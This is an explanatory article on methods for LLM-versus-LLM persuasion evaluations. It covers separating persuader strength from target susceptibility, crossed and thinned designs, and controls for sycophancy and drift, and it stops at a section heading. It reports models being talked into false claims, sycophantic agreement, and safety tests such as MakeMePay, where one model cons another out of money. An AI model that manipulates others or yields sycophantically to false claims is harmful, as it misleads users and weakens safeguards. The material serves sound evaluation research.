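# Separating persuader strength from target susceptibility in tests where AI models try to influence each other

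## Why one persuasion score can describe two different models

Large language models (LLMs) can write arguments that change minds, and some developers now test for this ability before they release a model. In many of these tests, a second LLM replaces the human audience. It states its position on a question, the first model argues with it, and it states its position again. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) note in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* that researchers can run such tests on many models at scale and can include kinds of manipulation that would be difficult or unethical to try on human volunteers.

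The outcome is usually a score credited to the model that did the arguing, but the listening model also affects it. A large change of position may come from a skilled arguer, a listener that gives way to almost anyone, or something about the combination of those two models.

Persuasion research has long studied speakers and audiences separately, and work on AI has begun to do the same. *Must Read*, a survey of computational persuasion by Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), starts from the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence another's mental state through communication, where the other remains free to choose. It reviews AI as a persuader and AI as a "persuadee" separately because the two roles carry different risks.

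### The basic experiment

*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with all the usual parts. One model, the *persuader*, is instructed to argue for a claim whatever position it would otherwise take. The other is the *target*, which other papers also call the persuadee, skeptic, listener or receiver. The target reads a claim, such as that shops should be free to sell lab-grown meat, and replies with a short message and a score from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). The persuader then has one turn to argue in the short version and up to four in the long version, where the target replies and gives a new score after each turn. The test ends with a prompt for the target's final decision. For each claim, every persuader paired with a given target faces the same opening message and score, so none gets an easier start than another.

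The *belief shift* is the change in the target's stated position, positive when it moves toward the persuader's side. A stated position may not reflect what the target believes. In one of these conversations, Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, ended in complete support of the claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach. The reason it gave was that the claim makes a useful joke for teaching children about nutrition.

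A target that starts at 4 can rise by only one point, while a target that starts at 1 can rise by four. Bozdag and colleagues therefore divide each change by the room available in that direction:

- when the score rises or stays put: (final − initial) / (5 − initial)
- when it falls: (final − initial) / (initial − 1)

A move from 2 to 4 scores 2/3, and a move from 3 to 2 scores −1/2. Without a correction like this, targets that start out opposed would look more gullible than targets that start out half convinced. The correction also has a drawback, because a move from 4 to 5 scores higher (1) than a move from 1 to 4 (3/4).

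### Two results and two missing ones

This invented example uses four models and a scale of agreement from 0 to 100. Persuader A argues with target Y and moves it 17 points on average. Persuader B argues with target X and moves it 29 points. On these figures, B is the better persuader by 12 points.

Now let each persuader meet the other's target as well.

| Belief shift | Target X | Target Y | Persuader's average |
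|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader A | 47 | 17 | 32 |
| Persuader B | 29 | 7 | 18 |
| Target's average | 38 | 12 | 25 |

A beats B against both targets, by 18 points with X and by 10 with Y. B scored high in the first comparison because its target was X, which shifts a lot with either persuader.

If the two extra cells had both been 23, B would have averaged 26 and A only 20, and the first impression would have been right. The original pair of results fits either table equally well. More conversations between the same two pairs would not show which table is right, because they would only estimate the 17 and the 29 more precisely. A *crossed design*, an evaluation in which several persuaders each meet the same several targets, settles the question.

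### The parts of a belief shift

Behind the table stands a simple sum:

**belief shift = overall average + persuader effect + target effect + pairing effect + noise**

The *overall average* is the shift that a typical pair produces in this test, here 25 points. It includes the effects of whatever the conversations have in common, such as the choice of claims, the wording of the prompts and the number of turns. When Bozdag and colleagues gave persuaders four turns instead of one, shifts generally grew, and that increase can't be attributed to any single persuader.

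The *persuader effect* is how much more or less than average a model moves targets, after adjusting for which targets it met. In a full table, no adjustment is needed because every persuader met the same targets. A's effect is 32 − 25 = +7 and B's is −7. These effects are relative to the other persuaders in the table, so adding a much stronger third persuader would lower A's effect even if A argued exactly as before.

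A model's *target effect*, or susceptibility, is how much more or less than average it moves, after allowing for which persuaders it met. X has a target effect of +13 and Y of −13. B's misleading 12-point lead over A combines two differences. B's weaker arguing lowered its score by 14 points relative to A's, and its easier target raised it by 26.

An early experiment by Breum, Egdal and colleagues (2023), in *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, shows how much the target can affect the persuasion rate when the persuader stays the same. One model, Llama-2-70B-chat, played both a "convincer" and a climate-change skeptic. The researchers kept the convincer's instructions fixed and wrote three versions of the skeptic: a soft one who was not entirely sure about climate change, a moderate one, and a hard one who was "difficult to convince". They ran 100 dialogues for each combination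 of skeptic and argument style. On average, the rate of persuasion fell by 48% from the soft skeptic to the moderate one, and by a further 73% from the moderate to the hard one, so the hard skeptic was persuaded about one seventh as often as the soft one. Since a few words of instruction changed one model's results this much, a "target" in these tests is best thought of as a model together with its prompt.

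The *pairing effect* is the part of a belief shift that is specific to one persuader-target pair and that the two models' averages don't explain. From the averages alone, A should move X by 25 + 7 + 13 = 45 points. The table has 47, so the pairing effect is +2. The other three cells work out at −2, −2 and +2. These effects are small enough to ignore, but pairing effects can be large. If the four cells were 40 and 10 in the first row and 10 and 40 in the second, every persuader and every target would average 25. All the persuader and target effects would then be zero, but each pair would be 15 points away from what the averages predict. Breum and colleagues found a mild case of this kind with styles of argument in place of persuader models. The styles kept largely the same order of effectiveness across the three skeptics, except that arguments from factual knowledge and from similarity were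 much less effective against the hard one.

The size of a pairing effect, and even its sign, depends on whether shifts are compared in points or as ratios. In points, A's advantage over B is larger with X (18, compared with 10 for Y). As a ratio, it is larger with Y, where A's shift is 2.4 times B's, compared with 1.6 times for X. An evaluator who wants to claim that a model is especially good against a particular target should say which scale the claim uses.

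*Noise* is the variation between runs that use the same models and the same claim. Bozdag and colleagues measured some of it by asking five target models five times for their opening position on the same claims. Four gave steady answers, with standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.12 points on the five-point scale. The smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, had a standard deviation of about half a point, and its recorded opening score matched its most frequent answer only 16% of the time. With a target like that, some of the apparent persuasion is random variation in the target's answers. Separating noise from a pairing effect requires repeated conversations in the same cell, and once a table has many models, repeats and gaps, a fitted statistical model replaces the simple averages.

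The sum has no separate term for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with whoever is speaking to it, whatever the quality of the argument. A sycophantic target moves for strong and weak persuaders alike, so in a crossed table its sycophancy ends up mostly in its target effect, where it looks the same as openness to good reasons. Bozdag and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in their long conversations about false claims. Targets reported rising agreement while the persuader was talking, then dropped back when the last prompt asked them about the original claim again. They attribute some of this to conversational pressure and some to conversations in which the target changed the persuader's mind, so that the two ended up agreeing about something other than the claim. A crossed design cannot separate these cases by itself, because it divides the movement between the two models without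 showing why the target moved.

### Who needs which number

A developer who wants to know whether a new model would be dangerous as an influencer needs to measure its persuader effect. Regulators have begun to ask for similar assessments. As Dementaviciute and colleagues note, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that providers of the most capable models commit to assessing, and Google DeepMind's safety framework also covers manipulation. If the stand-in audience in such an assessment is too easily persuaded, the model looks more dangerous than it is. The more worrying mistake is to underestimate the danger, which can happen when the audience is unusually stubborn.

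Someone who deploys a model among other agents, by contrast, needs to know the target effect, which a ranking of persuaders doesn't measure. Customers may try to talk the model past a financial or medical safeguard, or a rogue agent may spread false information through the group. The model may also have to grade other models' output, a job in which Bozdag and colleagues, in their survey, see susceptibility as a threat to the evaluation itself.

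*Persuade Me if You Can* shows that models with similar persuader strength can differ widely in susceptibility. Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o were about equally effective as persuaders, and both were roughly 30% more effective than Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. But when they were the targets of false claims, GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant than Llama. The persuader scores alone would not have revealed this difference.

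A model's strength as a persuader does not reliably predict how easily it is persuaded. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), the models that ranked highest as persuaders, including Mistral and Phi-3, were also among the easiest to persuade. By contrast, Bozdag and colleagues found in an extension of their own test that OpenAI's o4-mini was both the most effective persuader and the least susceptible target. The target may also affect the outcome much more than the persuader does. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues had agents ask one another for money. They found that the identity of the agent holding the money explained 47% of the variance in the amount transferred, while the identity of the agent asking explained 2% (22% and 4% without the most extreme agents).

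A high persuader effect is a warning sign in a safety assessment, but a low target effect can also be a problem. A model that nobody can persuade will also ignore valid corrections, and Bozdag and colleagues list dangerous resistance to factual correction among the faults developers should check for before release. The two GPT-4o models in their study resisted false claims but were more open to persuasion on matters of opinion, which is closer to what most users would want. An average over both kinds of claim would have hidden this difference.

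### Fixed targets and models that played both parts

Few early automated tests could have produced a table like the one above. Some used a single target throughout. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety report for its o1 model, includes two such tests. In MakeMePay, a con artist tries to get money from a "mark" who has just received $100. In MakeMeSay, the persuader must get the other model to say a codeword without realising it. GPT-4o always played the target in both games.

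When every persuader faces the same target, the target effect is the same in every score, so subtracting one persuader's score from another's removes it. In the invented table, a test with only Y would give A 17 and B 7, and a test with only X would give A 47 and B 29. Both tests rank the persuaders correctly, though the differences between their scores still include pairing effects. Each score on its own also still includes the target effect. The safety-trained version of o1 obtained a payment in 27% of 1,000 conversations and took 4% of the money on offer, and both figures depend as much on GPT-4o's caution as on o1's skill.

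Other tests use self-play, in which the evaluated model is also the target. Of the nine published methods that Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted for their comparison, three originally worked this way: one about eating less meat, one about false factual claims and one in which a model defends a wrong answer in a group debate. They replaced the self-played target with one model for all, reasoning that self-play mixes a model's persuasiveness with its own resistance. In the invented table, if A and Y are the same model, and B and X are the same model, self-play yields the 17 and the 29 of the first comparison, and the better persuader scores lower because it is also harder to persuade.

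Researchers were nonetheless using crossed tables by 2025. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025), whose false-claim method is one of those three, also reports a four-by-four game in which models played persuader and listener against one another. Bozdag and colleagues ran their long conversations with five models in both roles, which makes 25 pairs, including five that match a model with itself.

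## Choosing which persuaders meet which targets

A crossed table can separate persuader strength from target susceptibility, which two isolated results cannot do, but it requires more runs, and some evaluations don't need every pairing. Evaluators choose among four main designs. In self-pairing, each model argues with a copy of itself. In a fixed-target design, every persuader meets the same target. In a panel design, every persuader meets the same small group of targets. In a round robin, every model plays both roles against every other model.

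### What each design can identify

Self-pairing, in which each model tries to persuade a copy of itself, yields one result per model that mixes the persuader effect with the target effect. Fifteen models give 15 results but 30 unknown effects, so no number of conversations can separate them. The design is better suited to measuring how far copies of one model would influence each other in a system built from them. It is also biased as a measure of persuasion in general, because a model may respond differently to arguments in its own style.

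A fixed target allows a fair comparison of persuaders, but only for that target, because the differences between their scores still include pairing effects. In the earlier example with large pairing effects, A moved X by 40 points and Y by 10, and B did the reverse. A would therefore lead B by 30 points in a test on X and trail by 30 in a test on Y. Neither test would show which is more persuasive in general, so a careful evaluator who tested on X would claim only that A moves X more than B does. If the evaluator later replaces an ageing target with a newer model, the old scores won't be comparable with new ones unless the earlier persuaders are tested on the new target too.

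With a panel of targets, the evaluator can see whether the persuaders' ranking changes between targets. Averaging over the panel also dilutes each pairing effect. If a pairing effect shifts the result with one target by 15 points, the persuader's score shifts by 15 points when that target is the only one, but by 5 when there are three. The evaluator can estimate target effects for the panel members, but not for the persuaders under test unless they are also on the panel. The panel can consist of different models or of different characters that one model plays. The number of targets needed depends on how much targets differ from one another.

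Only the round robin gives every model both a persuader effect and a target effect, so an evaluator can check whether the strongest persuaders are also the hardest to persuade. If the evaluator leaves out self-pairs, simple averages become slightly unfair, because no persuader meets itself as a target. For example, if one model in a round robin of three has a target effect of −14 points, the other two have an average target effect of +7, which raises the first model's average as a persuader by 7 points. Among 15 models, the same advantage is only 1 point. Fitting a statistical model can remove this advantage.

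### Targets that yield to everyone or to no one

A fixed target can be fair but of little use. If it almost always yields, even weak persuaders score close to 100% and strong ones have no room to do better (a *ceiling effect*). If it almost never yields, every persuader scores near zero (a *floor effect*).

To calculate the loss, suppose A's odds of success (successes per failure) are three times B's against any target. The last column below shows roughly how many conversations each persuader needs before the difference is twice its standard error, a common minimum for treating a difference as real.

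| Target | B succeeds | A succeeds | Difference | Conversations per persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly balanced | 50% | 75% | 25 points | 28 |
| Almost always yields | 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 points | 1,200 |
| Almost never yields | 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 points | 410 |

With 100 conversations each, the balanced target would clearly separate the two persuaders. The target that almost always yields would resist B about once and A perhaps not at all, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

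Published benchmarks show the same compression. *A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) introduces ATF-Persu, a test whose targets are models playing 1,000 characters across 200 topics. Each character has a history that explains its opinion. For example, two people may both find camping exhausting, one because her tent leaked and the other because she did all the driving and cooking, and a better tent would help only the first. The paper compares ATF-Persu with three older benchmarks, CToMPersu, DailyPersuasion and INSPIRED, and tests three ways of prompting the persuader. Under "Direct", the persuader simply writes an argument. Under "Meta", it plans from a guess at the target's beliefs and desires. Under "Strategic", it revises its arguments as it estimates the target's changing stance.

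With the DeepSeek model in both roles, Strategic succeeded in 89 to 100% of cases on the older benchmarks and in 37% on ATF-Persu. The success rates on INSPIRED and ATF-Persu, in percent, show what this means for comparisons between methods:

| Target and judge | Benchmark | Direct | Meta | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | INSPIRED | 99.3 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek | ATF-Persu | 19.5 | 21.5 | 37.4 |
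| GPT-5 nano | INSPIRED | 78.8 | 75.4 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | ATF-Persu | 25.2 | 34.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | INSPIRED | 85.2 | 93.3 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | ATF-Persu | 4.9 | 6.1 | 10.0 |

With DeepSeek as the target, the three methods score within 1.4 points of one another on INSPIRED, which is too close to show that one is better. On ATF-Persu, their scores against the same target are spread over 18 points.

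The last row comes close to the opposite problem. Strategic leads Direct by only 5 points with Qwen as the target, compared with 18 points with DeepSeek. Its advantage in odds is similar for both targets, since it multiplies the odds of success by about 2.1 against Qwen and about 2.5 against DeepSeek. Most of the drop in points is therefore a floor effect. The 5-point lead is still real, since the results varied by less than a point across three runs, but Meta's lead over Direct is barely larger than that variation.

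Three features of the experiment limit what these figures can show about targets and persuaders. DeepSeek wrote every persuasive message, so the table ranks methods of persuasion but can't show which model persuades best. The model that played the target also judged whether persuasion had succeeded, so a low rate could mean that the target was hard to persuade or that the judge was strict. Each benchmark also kept its own definition of success. ATF-Persu requires explicit acceptance with no condition left unmet, which would lower its rates even if its characters were no harder to persuade.

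An evaluator can avoid most floor and ceiling effects by piloting a weak and a strong persuader against each candidate target and keeping the targets whose scores have room to rise and fall. A pilot result applies only to the combination of target model, character and topic that was tested. For example, INSPIRED is close to its ceiling when DeepSeek plays the target but not when GPT-5 nano does. Persuaders also improve, so a panel that will be used for years needs a few targets that today's models can hardly move.

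### An early grid and its averages

In 2025, Bozdag and colleagues ran one of the first large crossed evaluations. They used seven models: Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B from Meta, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, and Claude 2, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic. The persuaders argued for 961 subjective claims about politics, ethics and society, and for 817 false claims. The false claims were wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a set that tests whether models repeat common human errors.

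All seven models served as persuaders, but only five served as targets. For the long conversations, the researchers dropped Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus as persuaders to save money, which left the five-by-five table of 25 pairs. This still required 24,025 long conversations about subjective claims and 20,425 about false ones, before excluding the few per cent that failed because a model refused or answered in the wrong format.

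Each row of the table is a persuader and each column is a target. A persuader's effectiveness is its row average, and a target's susceptibility is its column average. Both averages use the scale that corrects for how much room the target had to move, and a fifth of each comes from the model trying to persuade itself.

The researchers' main result is that persuader scores stayed fairly stable across settings, while susceptibility did not. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were the strongest persuaders and Claude 3 Haiku the weakest in long conversations about subjective claims, much as in short ones. Llama-3.3-70B was also the strongest when the claims were false. The one notable exception was Claude 3 Haiku, which was more effective on false claims. The researchers attribute this to conversations that had drifted away from the claim.

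The order of the targets changed much more:

- In short conversations about subjective claims, Llama-3.3-70B was the easiest to persuade and GPT-4o was comparatively resistant.
- In long conversations about the same claims, Haiku was the easiest, and GPT-4o gave way more than GPT-4o-mini did.
- On false claims, the two GPT models were by far the most resistant.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have replaced them, so the rankings are out of date. The contrast between stable persuaders and changeable targets is more likely to last, because other experiments found similar patterns. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024), which preceded *Persuade Me if You Can*, tested models in both roles on moral dilemmas and found susceptibility "far more variable" than the ability to persuade. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B changed their chosen action in almost half of the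 ambiguous dilemmas, but persuasion had little effect on any model when the right choice was clear. Similarly, in Zhuang and colleagues' results with Direct prompting, GPT-5 nano was the hardest of the three targets to persuade on INSPIRED and the easiest on ATF-Persu, although the change of judge may explain part of this difference.

In their summary for a 2026 conference, Bozdag and colleagues describe susceptibility as a distinct property that existing safety evaluations don't capture. A susceptibility score needs to specify the type of claim tested. A model that resists false claims about science may still be swayed by any argument about school uniforms, so an evaluator who cares about both has to test both. Applying a ranking of persuaders from one type of claim to another carries less risk, but the evidence for this is thin. It comes mostly from five persuaders, and Llama-3.3-70B and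 GPT-4o were much more persuasive than Haiku. Persuaders closer in strength could easily rank differently on another type of claim.

### What a full grid costs and how to thin it

A round robin of 15 models has 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs, because A persuading B and B persuading A are separate tests. If the persuader argues both sides of 15 topics, each pair needs 30 conversations, and the whole grid needs 210 × 30 = 6,300. In the long format that Bozdag and colleagues used, a conversation has up to nine messages, so the grid needs up to 56,700 model responses, not counting repeat conversations to measure noise. A sixteenth model would add 900 conversations.

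The table compares the smaller designs, assuming the fixed targets come from outside the 15 models. The thinned round robin in the fourth row is explained below.

| Design | Ordered pairs | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Self-pairing only | 15 | 450 |
| One fixed target | 15 | 450 |
| Panel of three fixed targets | 45 | 1,350 |
| Thinned round robin | 75 | 2,250 |
| Full round robin | 210 | 6,300 |

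A thinned round robin omits most of the pairs but still scores every model as both persuader and target. This works because two persuaders can be compared without meeting all the same targets. Labour economists use the same principle to tell whether a firm pays well or employs people who would earn well anywhere. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa, 2026) explains the standard method, which treats the logarithm of a wage as a worker effect plus a firm effect and separates the two by following workers who change firms. If nobody has moved between firms 1 and 2, but some workers have moved between each of them and firm 3, the economist can compare each with firm 3 and subtract.

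The same calculation can compare two persuaders that have no target in common, using four results. Persuader A moves target X by 40 points, and B moves X by 30. B moves target Y by 12, and C moves Y by 17. The raw scores of 40 and 17 make A look far stronger than C. But A beats B by 10 points on X, and C beats B by 5 on Y, so A's estimated lead over C is only 10 − 5 = 5 points. This estimate assumes that pairing effects are small. It also includes noise from four results, while a direct comparison on one shared target would include noise from two.

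A good thinned grid therefore keeps the chains between persuaders short. With 15 models, one way is to number them around a circle and have each one try to persuade the models 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9 places ahead. Model 1 then tries to persuade models 2, 3, 4, 7 and 10, while model 8 tries to persuade 9, 10, 11, 14 and 2, so they share targets 2 and 10. Any two persuaders share at least one target, each target is paired with five persuaders, and the grid has 75 pairs instead of 210.

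An even smaller schedule would let each model persuade only the next two around the circle, for 30 pairs and 900 conversations. This still links all the persuaders, but those on opposite sides of the circle are connected only through a chain of seven targets. If the average for each pair has a standard error of 3 points and there are no pairing effects, the estimated difference between two persuaders has a standard error of about 8 points for opposite persuaders and about 4 for neighbours. With the 75-pair schedule, it is about 2 points for any two persuaders. Only part of this improvement comes from the extra conversations, because running all 2,250 conversations on the 30-pair schedule would still give standard errors of about 5 points for opposite persuaders and 2.6 for neighbours.

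*Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* (Jochmans and Weidner, 2016) gives the general theory. The precision of such estimates depends on how well connected the network of pairings is. The paper measures this by the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the network's normalised Laplacian matrix, which is lower when the network is easier to split by removing links. For 15 models, this eigenvalue is about 0.02 for the 30-pair schedule, 0.52 for the 75-pair one and 0.93 for the full round robin. A poorly connected network can also make results look more certain than they are. In data on elementary-school teachers in North Carolina, Jochmans and Weidner found that conventional standard errors were on average about 40% smaller than the true variation of the estimates.

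However cleverly the schedule is thinned, the evaluator learns nothing about the pairing effects of pairs that never met, and each remaining pair has more weight in the persuader's average. If a persuader's result with one target is off by 15 points because of an unusual pairing, its average shifts by 3 points when it has five targets and by about 1 when it has fourteen.

### When the grid splits into unconnected groups

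If no chain of shared targets links two groups of persuaders, the results can't be used to compare the groups' strength. Suppose persuaders A and B argue only with target X, while persuader C argues only with target Y and moves it 17 points. Raising the estimate of C's strength by 10 points and lowering the estimate of Y's susceptibility by 10 leaves the predicted result at 17, so both sets of estimates fit the data equally well.

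Such a split is easy to create by accident, because each model counts as two separate points in the network, one as a persuader and one as a target. An evaluator might have several models from each of two developers and, to avoid testing models against their own family, run every pairing across the two developers in both directions. Every model then plays both roles, but the first developer's persuaders meet only the second developer's targets, and vice versa, so no target hears persuaders from both. If the first developer's models move their targets by 30 points and the second's move theirs by 20, the first developer's models may be better persuaders or the second's may be easier to persuade.

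One pairing within a family would connect the two groups, but every comparison between them would depend on that one result. A pairing effect of 10 points would shift all of those comparisons by 10 points. It is safer to add one outside target that all the persuaders argue with. For 15 models, this adds 15 pairs and 450 conversations.

An evaluator can check a schedule for splits in a few minutes, using a simple procedure adapted from Bonhomme and colleagues. The evaluator starts with one persuader and adds every target it argues with, then every persuader that argues with any of those targets, and repeats these steps until the group stops growing. Any persuader or target still outside belongs to a separate group, and the evaluator needs to add pairings that connect the groups before the run starts.

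The check is important because some software produces scores for a split grid without a warning. Jochmans and Weidner note that each group then needs its own zero point. A persuader that scores +5 in one group is 5 points better than that group's average, but it may be better or worse than a persuader that scores −5 in another. Mixed-effects models, which assume that all the effects come from a common distribution, make the problem harder to notice. *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023) explains that they give an estimate for every member of the network, connected or not, although the statistical quality of the estimates still depends on the connections. No target links the unconnected groups, so the estimated difference between them comes from the assumed distribution.

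Ratings based on wins and losses fail in a similar way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) critiques Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between two models' answers. It includes a simulation with seven models of known strength. The ranking matched the true order after 2,000 contests on a well-connected schedule, but four models were out of place after 2,000 contests on a disconnected one. The paper also cites an older mathematical result that such ratings have no finite solution if one group of contestants wins every contest against the rest. A persuader that succeeds against every target creates this situation, so a ceiling effect can leave the ratings without a finite solution even when the schedule is well connected.

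A shared target's susceptibility also has to stay the same across the conversations used to compare persuaders. In another simulation from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, four models competed on two kinds of task, and the mix of tasks changed halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final ranking. A similar problem can arise when evaluators extend a persuasion grid over several years. If the earlier persuaders argued with GPT-4o about subjective claims and the later ones argue with it about false claims, the results of Bozdag and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o will be much harder to persuade in the second round. The later persuaders would look weaker for that reason alone. To keep the two rounds comparable, evaluators have to test some of the old persuaders again under the new conditions.

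Missing pairings are less likely to bias the results if the evaluator planned them than if the models caused them. The economists' method assumes that chance influences on wages are unrelated to who works where, which Bonhomme and colleagues call controversial for real labour markets. An evaluator can meet the equivalent condition by fixing the schedule before seeing any results, but refusals can then break it. In the study by Bozdag and colleagues, over 96% of the conversations about subjective claims and 99% of those about false claims ran successfully, and Claude 3 Haiku caused the most failures as persuader. At those rates, the effect on the averages is probably small. But if a persuader refused the half of its assignments with the hardest claims, its average would cover easier claims than the other persuaders' averages, and it would look stronger than it is.

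## Measuring the part of a belief shift that the persuader caused

Each cell of a crossed table holds an average belief shift, but some of that shift would have happened with any persuader, or with none. Targets vary their answers at random, drift toward a favoured answer, and often agree with anyone who repeats a claim. To isolate the persuader's effect, an evaluator needs careful measurements before and after the conversation, and comparison runs in which the target hears no arguments.

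### Probing the target before and after

A *probe* is a question to the target about its position. Before probing, the evaluator has to give every persuader the same starting point. Bozdag and colleagues did this by reusing one recorded opening for each claim.

A single recorded opening may not reflect the target's usual position, though. When Bozdag and colleagues asked their targets for a position five more times, even the four models with steady answers averaged 0.3 to 0.5 points away from the recorded score. Their repeated answers varied much less than that, so the gap probably has a cause other than chance, such as a difference between the two prompts. If a target's usual position is 2.5 but its recorded opening is 2, the evaluator records a half-point shift when the target merely returns to its usual position. Every persuader benefits equally, so the comparison between persuaders stays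 fair, but the target looks more susceptible than it is.

The evaluator can avoid this by probing the target several times outside the conversation and choosing an opening close to the average answer. Repeated probes also reduce noise. If single answers have a standard deviation of half a point, as they did for Llama-3.1-8B, a shift calculated from one answer before the conversation and one after has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Averaging five answers before and five after reduces it to about 0.3. The conversations themselves still need to be repeated, because two conversations between the same pair can go differently.

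### Politeness and hidden probes

Developers train chat models partly on human ratings, which tend to reward agreeable replies. A target that tells the persuader it has made a good point and changes its score may therefore just be polite. The same model may give its old answer when asked the question outside that conversation.

Bozdag and colleagues had twelve graduate students read 125 conversations and judge whether the target agreed, disagreed or was neutral. The students' judgements matched the target's own scores 76% of the time, which suggests that the scores fairly summarise what the target wrote. But the scores and messages would also match if the target were agreeing only out of politeness, so this check can't show whether its belief changed.

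In a more informative check, they had the target answer the original factual question after a conversation about a false claim, choosing from a list that included the false answer. Among targets that had reported support for the false claim, 64 to 78% also picked it, depending on the model, so 22 to 36% of the apparent conversions did not carry over to a plain question.

DuET-PD, a test from *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025), leaves its probes out of the conversation history. The target first answers a multiple-choice question. It then receives three messages, which promote a wrong answer if it was right and the right answer if it was wrong. After each message, the researchers probe the target by asking the original question again and recording its answer. The target's next reply depends only on the text it receives, which omits the probe, so the probe can't influence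 later turns.

Probes that the target can see can change the belief shift being measured. In *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found that targets gave up their positions sooner when asked to state their confidence, though the researchers had expected the question to make targets more resistant. An evaluator who wants a measurement at every turn should therefore hide the probes from the target, or run some conversations with probes only at the start and end to check whether the extra questions affect the result.

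Even a hidden probe doesn't fully separate the target's answer from social pressure. If the evaluator asked the question in a fresh context, the target would give its original answer, because the conversation has not changed the model itself. The final probe therefore has to include the conversation, and the target may treat the question as coming from the persuader. The evaluator can test for this by attributing the final question to someone else and comparing the answers.

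*How Do LLMs Persuade? (2025)* trains simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations to find the point in a conversation where persuasion succeeds or fails, without asking the target what it believes. Evaluators can use this method only with models whose activations they can read, which excludes most commercial models.

### What each control removes

Suppose a persuader argues for a claim, and the target's score rises by 1.4 points on average. The evaluator then repeats the test with the same opening and the same probes, but changes what happens in between. The results might look like this:

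| Between the two probes | Average rise | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.1, from asking again |
| Unrelated text as long as the debate | 0.3 | 0.2, from length |
| The claim without reasons, padded to the same length | 1.0 | 0.7, from sycophancy |
| The persuader's arguments | 1.4 | 0.4, from argument |

Asking the target again with no conversation measures random drift. This drift doesn't average out if the evaluator chooses the persuader's side from the target's first answer. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule, in which the persuader supports a claim if the target's agreement starts at 50 or below on a 100-point scale and opposes it otherwise. On a five-point scale, a target with no settled view might answer 2 or 4 with equal probability. The persuader would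 argue for the claim after a 2 and against it after a 4. When the evaluator asks again, the target would average 3 in both cases, so it would seem to have moved one point toward the persuader's side even without a conversation.

A control with neutral text shows how much a long conversation shifts a belief by itself. Moore and colleagues included such a control when they tested AI persuaders on people. A participant might rate the claim that social media are making people stupid, discuss whether dogs are better than cats, and then rate the first claim again. People who discussed the claim itself shifted significantly more than this control group. This held for typed and spoken conversations, and for both standard claims and claims about participants' own lives. Because the researchers chose sides in the same way for everyone, the comparison also removes the false shift described above. However,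 the reported totals leave only nine people for the control group.

In the bare-assertion control, the target receives the claim with no argument for it. Every message in DuET-PD starts by asserting that the answer it promotes is correct. Six types of message add an appeal, for example to evidence, expert opinion or emotion, and the seventh is the assertion alone. Moore and colleagues use a "naive" persuader that sends one sentence each turn, declaring the claim true or false. Both controls are much shorter than the arguments they are compared with, so the difference between argument and assertion includes any effect of length. Padding the assertion with unrelated text would remove the length effect.

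All these subtractions assume that the persuader argued. If it refuses, the target has nothing to respond to, and Dementaviciute and colleagues score the attempt as zero.

### Why arguing both sides leaves sycophancy in place

The last control is to have the same persuader argue the opposite side from the same starting position. Three quantities describe what happens on both sides:

- *d* is the target's drift toward the "for" answer, including the effects of asking again and of length.
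- *c* is how far the target moves toward whatever the speaker says (sycophancy).
- *a* is how much the arguments add.

With movement toward the persuader's side counted as positive, the two results are:

**arguing for: *d* + *c* + *a***

**arguing against: −*d* + *c* + *a***

Drift helps a persuader arguing for the claim and hinders one arguing against it by the same amount. A sycophantic target follows the persuader in either direction, so *c* is positive in both lines. The average of the two lines is *c* + *a*, and half their difference is *d*.

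In the example above, the drift *d* is 0.3, the sycophancy *c* is 0.7 and the effect of the arguments *a* is 0.4. The persuader scores 1.4 when it argues for the claim and 0.8 when it argues against it. Averaging the two scores cancels the drift and gives 1.1, which still includes all of the sycophancy. To remove the sycophancy, the evaluator also has to run the bare assertion on both sides. Those runs score 1.0 and 0.4, which average 0.7. Subtracting 0.7 from 1.1 leaves 0.4, the shift that the arguments caused.

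Half the difference between the sides measures drift only if the arguments are equally good on both, because a better case on one side would produce the same numbers. Moore and colleagues found large gaps between sides when an ordinary LLM played the target. In one pair of conversations about whether felons should regain the vote, the target was an LLM with some extra information in its prompt. The persuader raised its belief from 0.01 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it started almost fully opposed, but did not move it at all when it started almost fully in favour. The better arguments may be on the side of restoring the vote, or the model may lean that way whatever it hears. Running the bare assertion on both sides would help distinguish these explanations, since a lean would show up there too.

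The cancellation also depends on the target starting from the same position for both sides. In the felon example, the target started at opposite ends of the scale. If long conversations pull targets toward the middle, the test counts that pull as persuasion in both directions, and averaging does not remove it. A test with this design still needs the neutral-text control.

### How much argument adds to assertion

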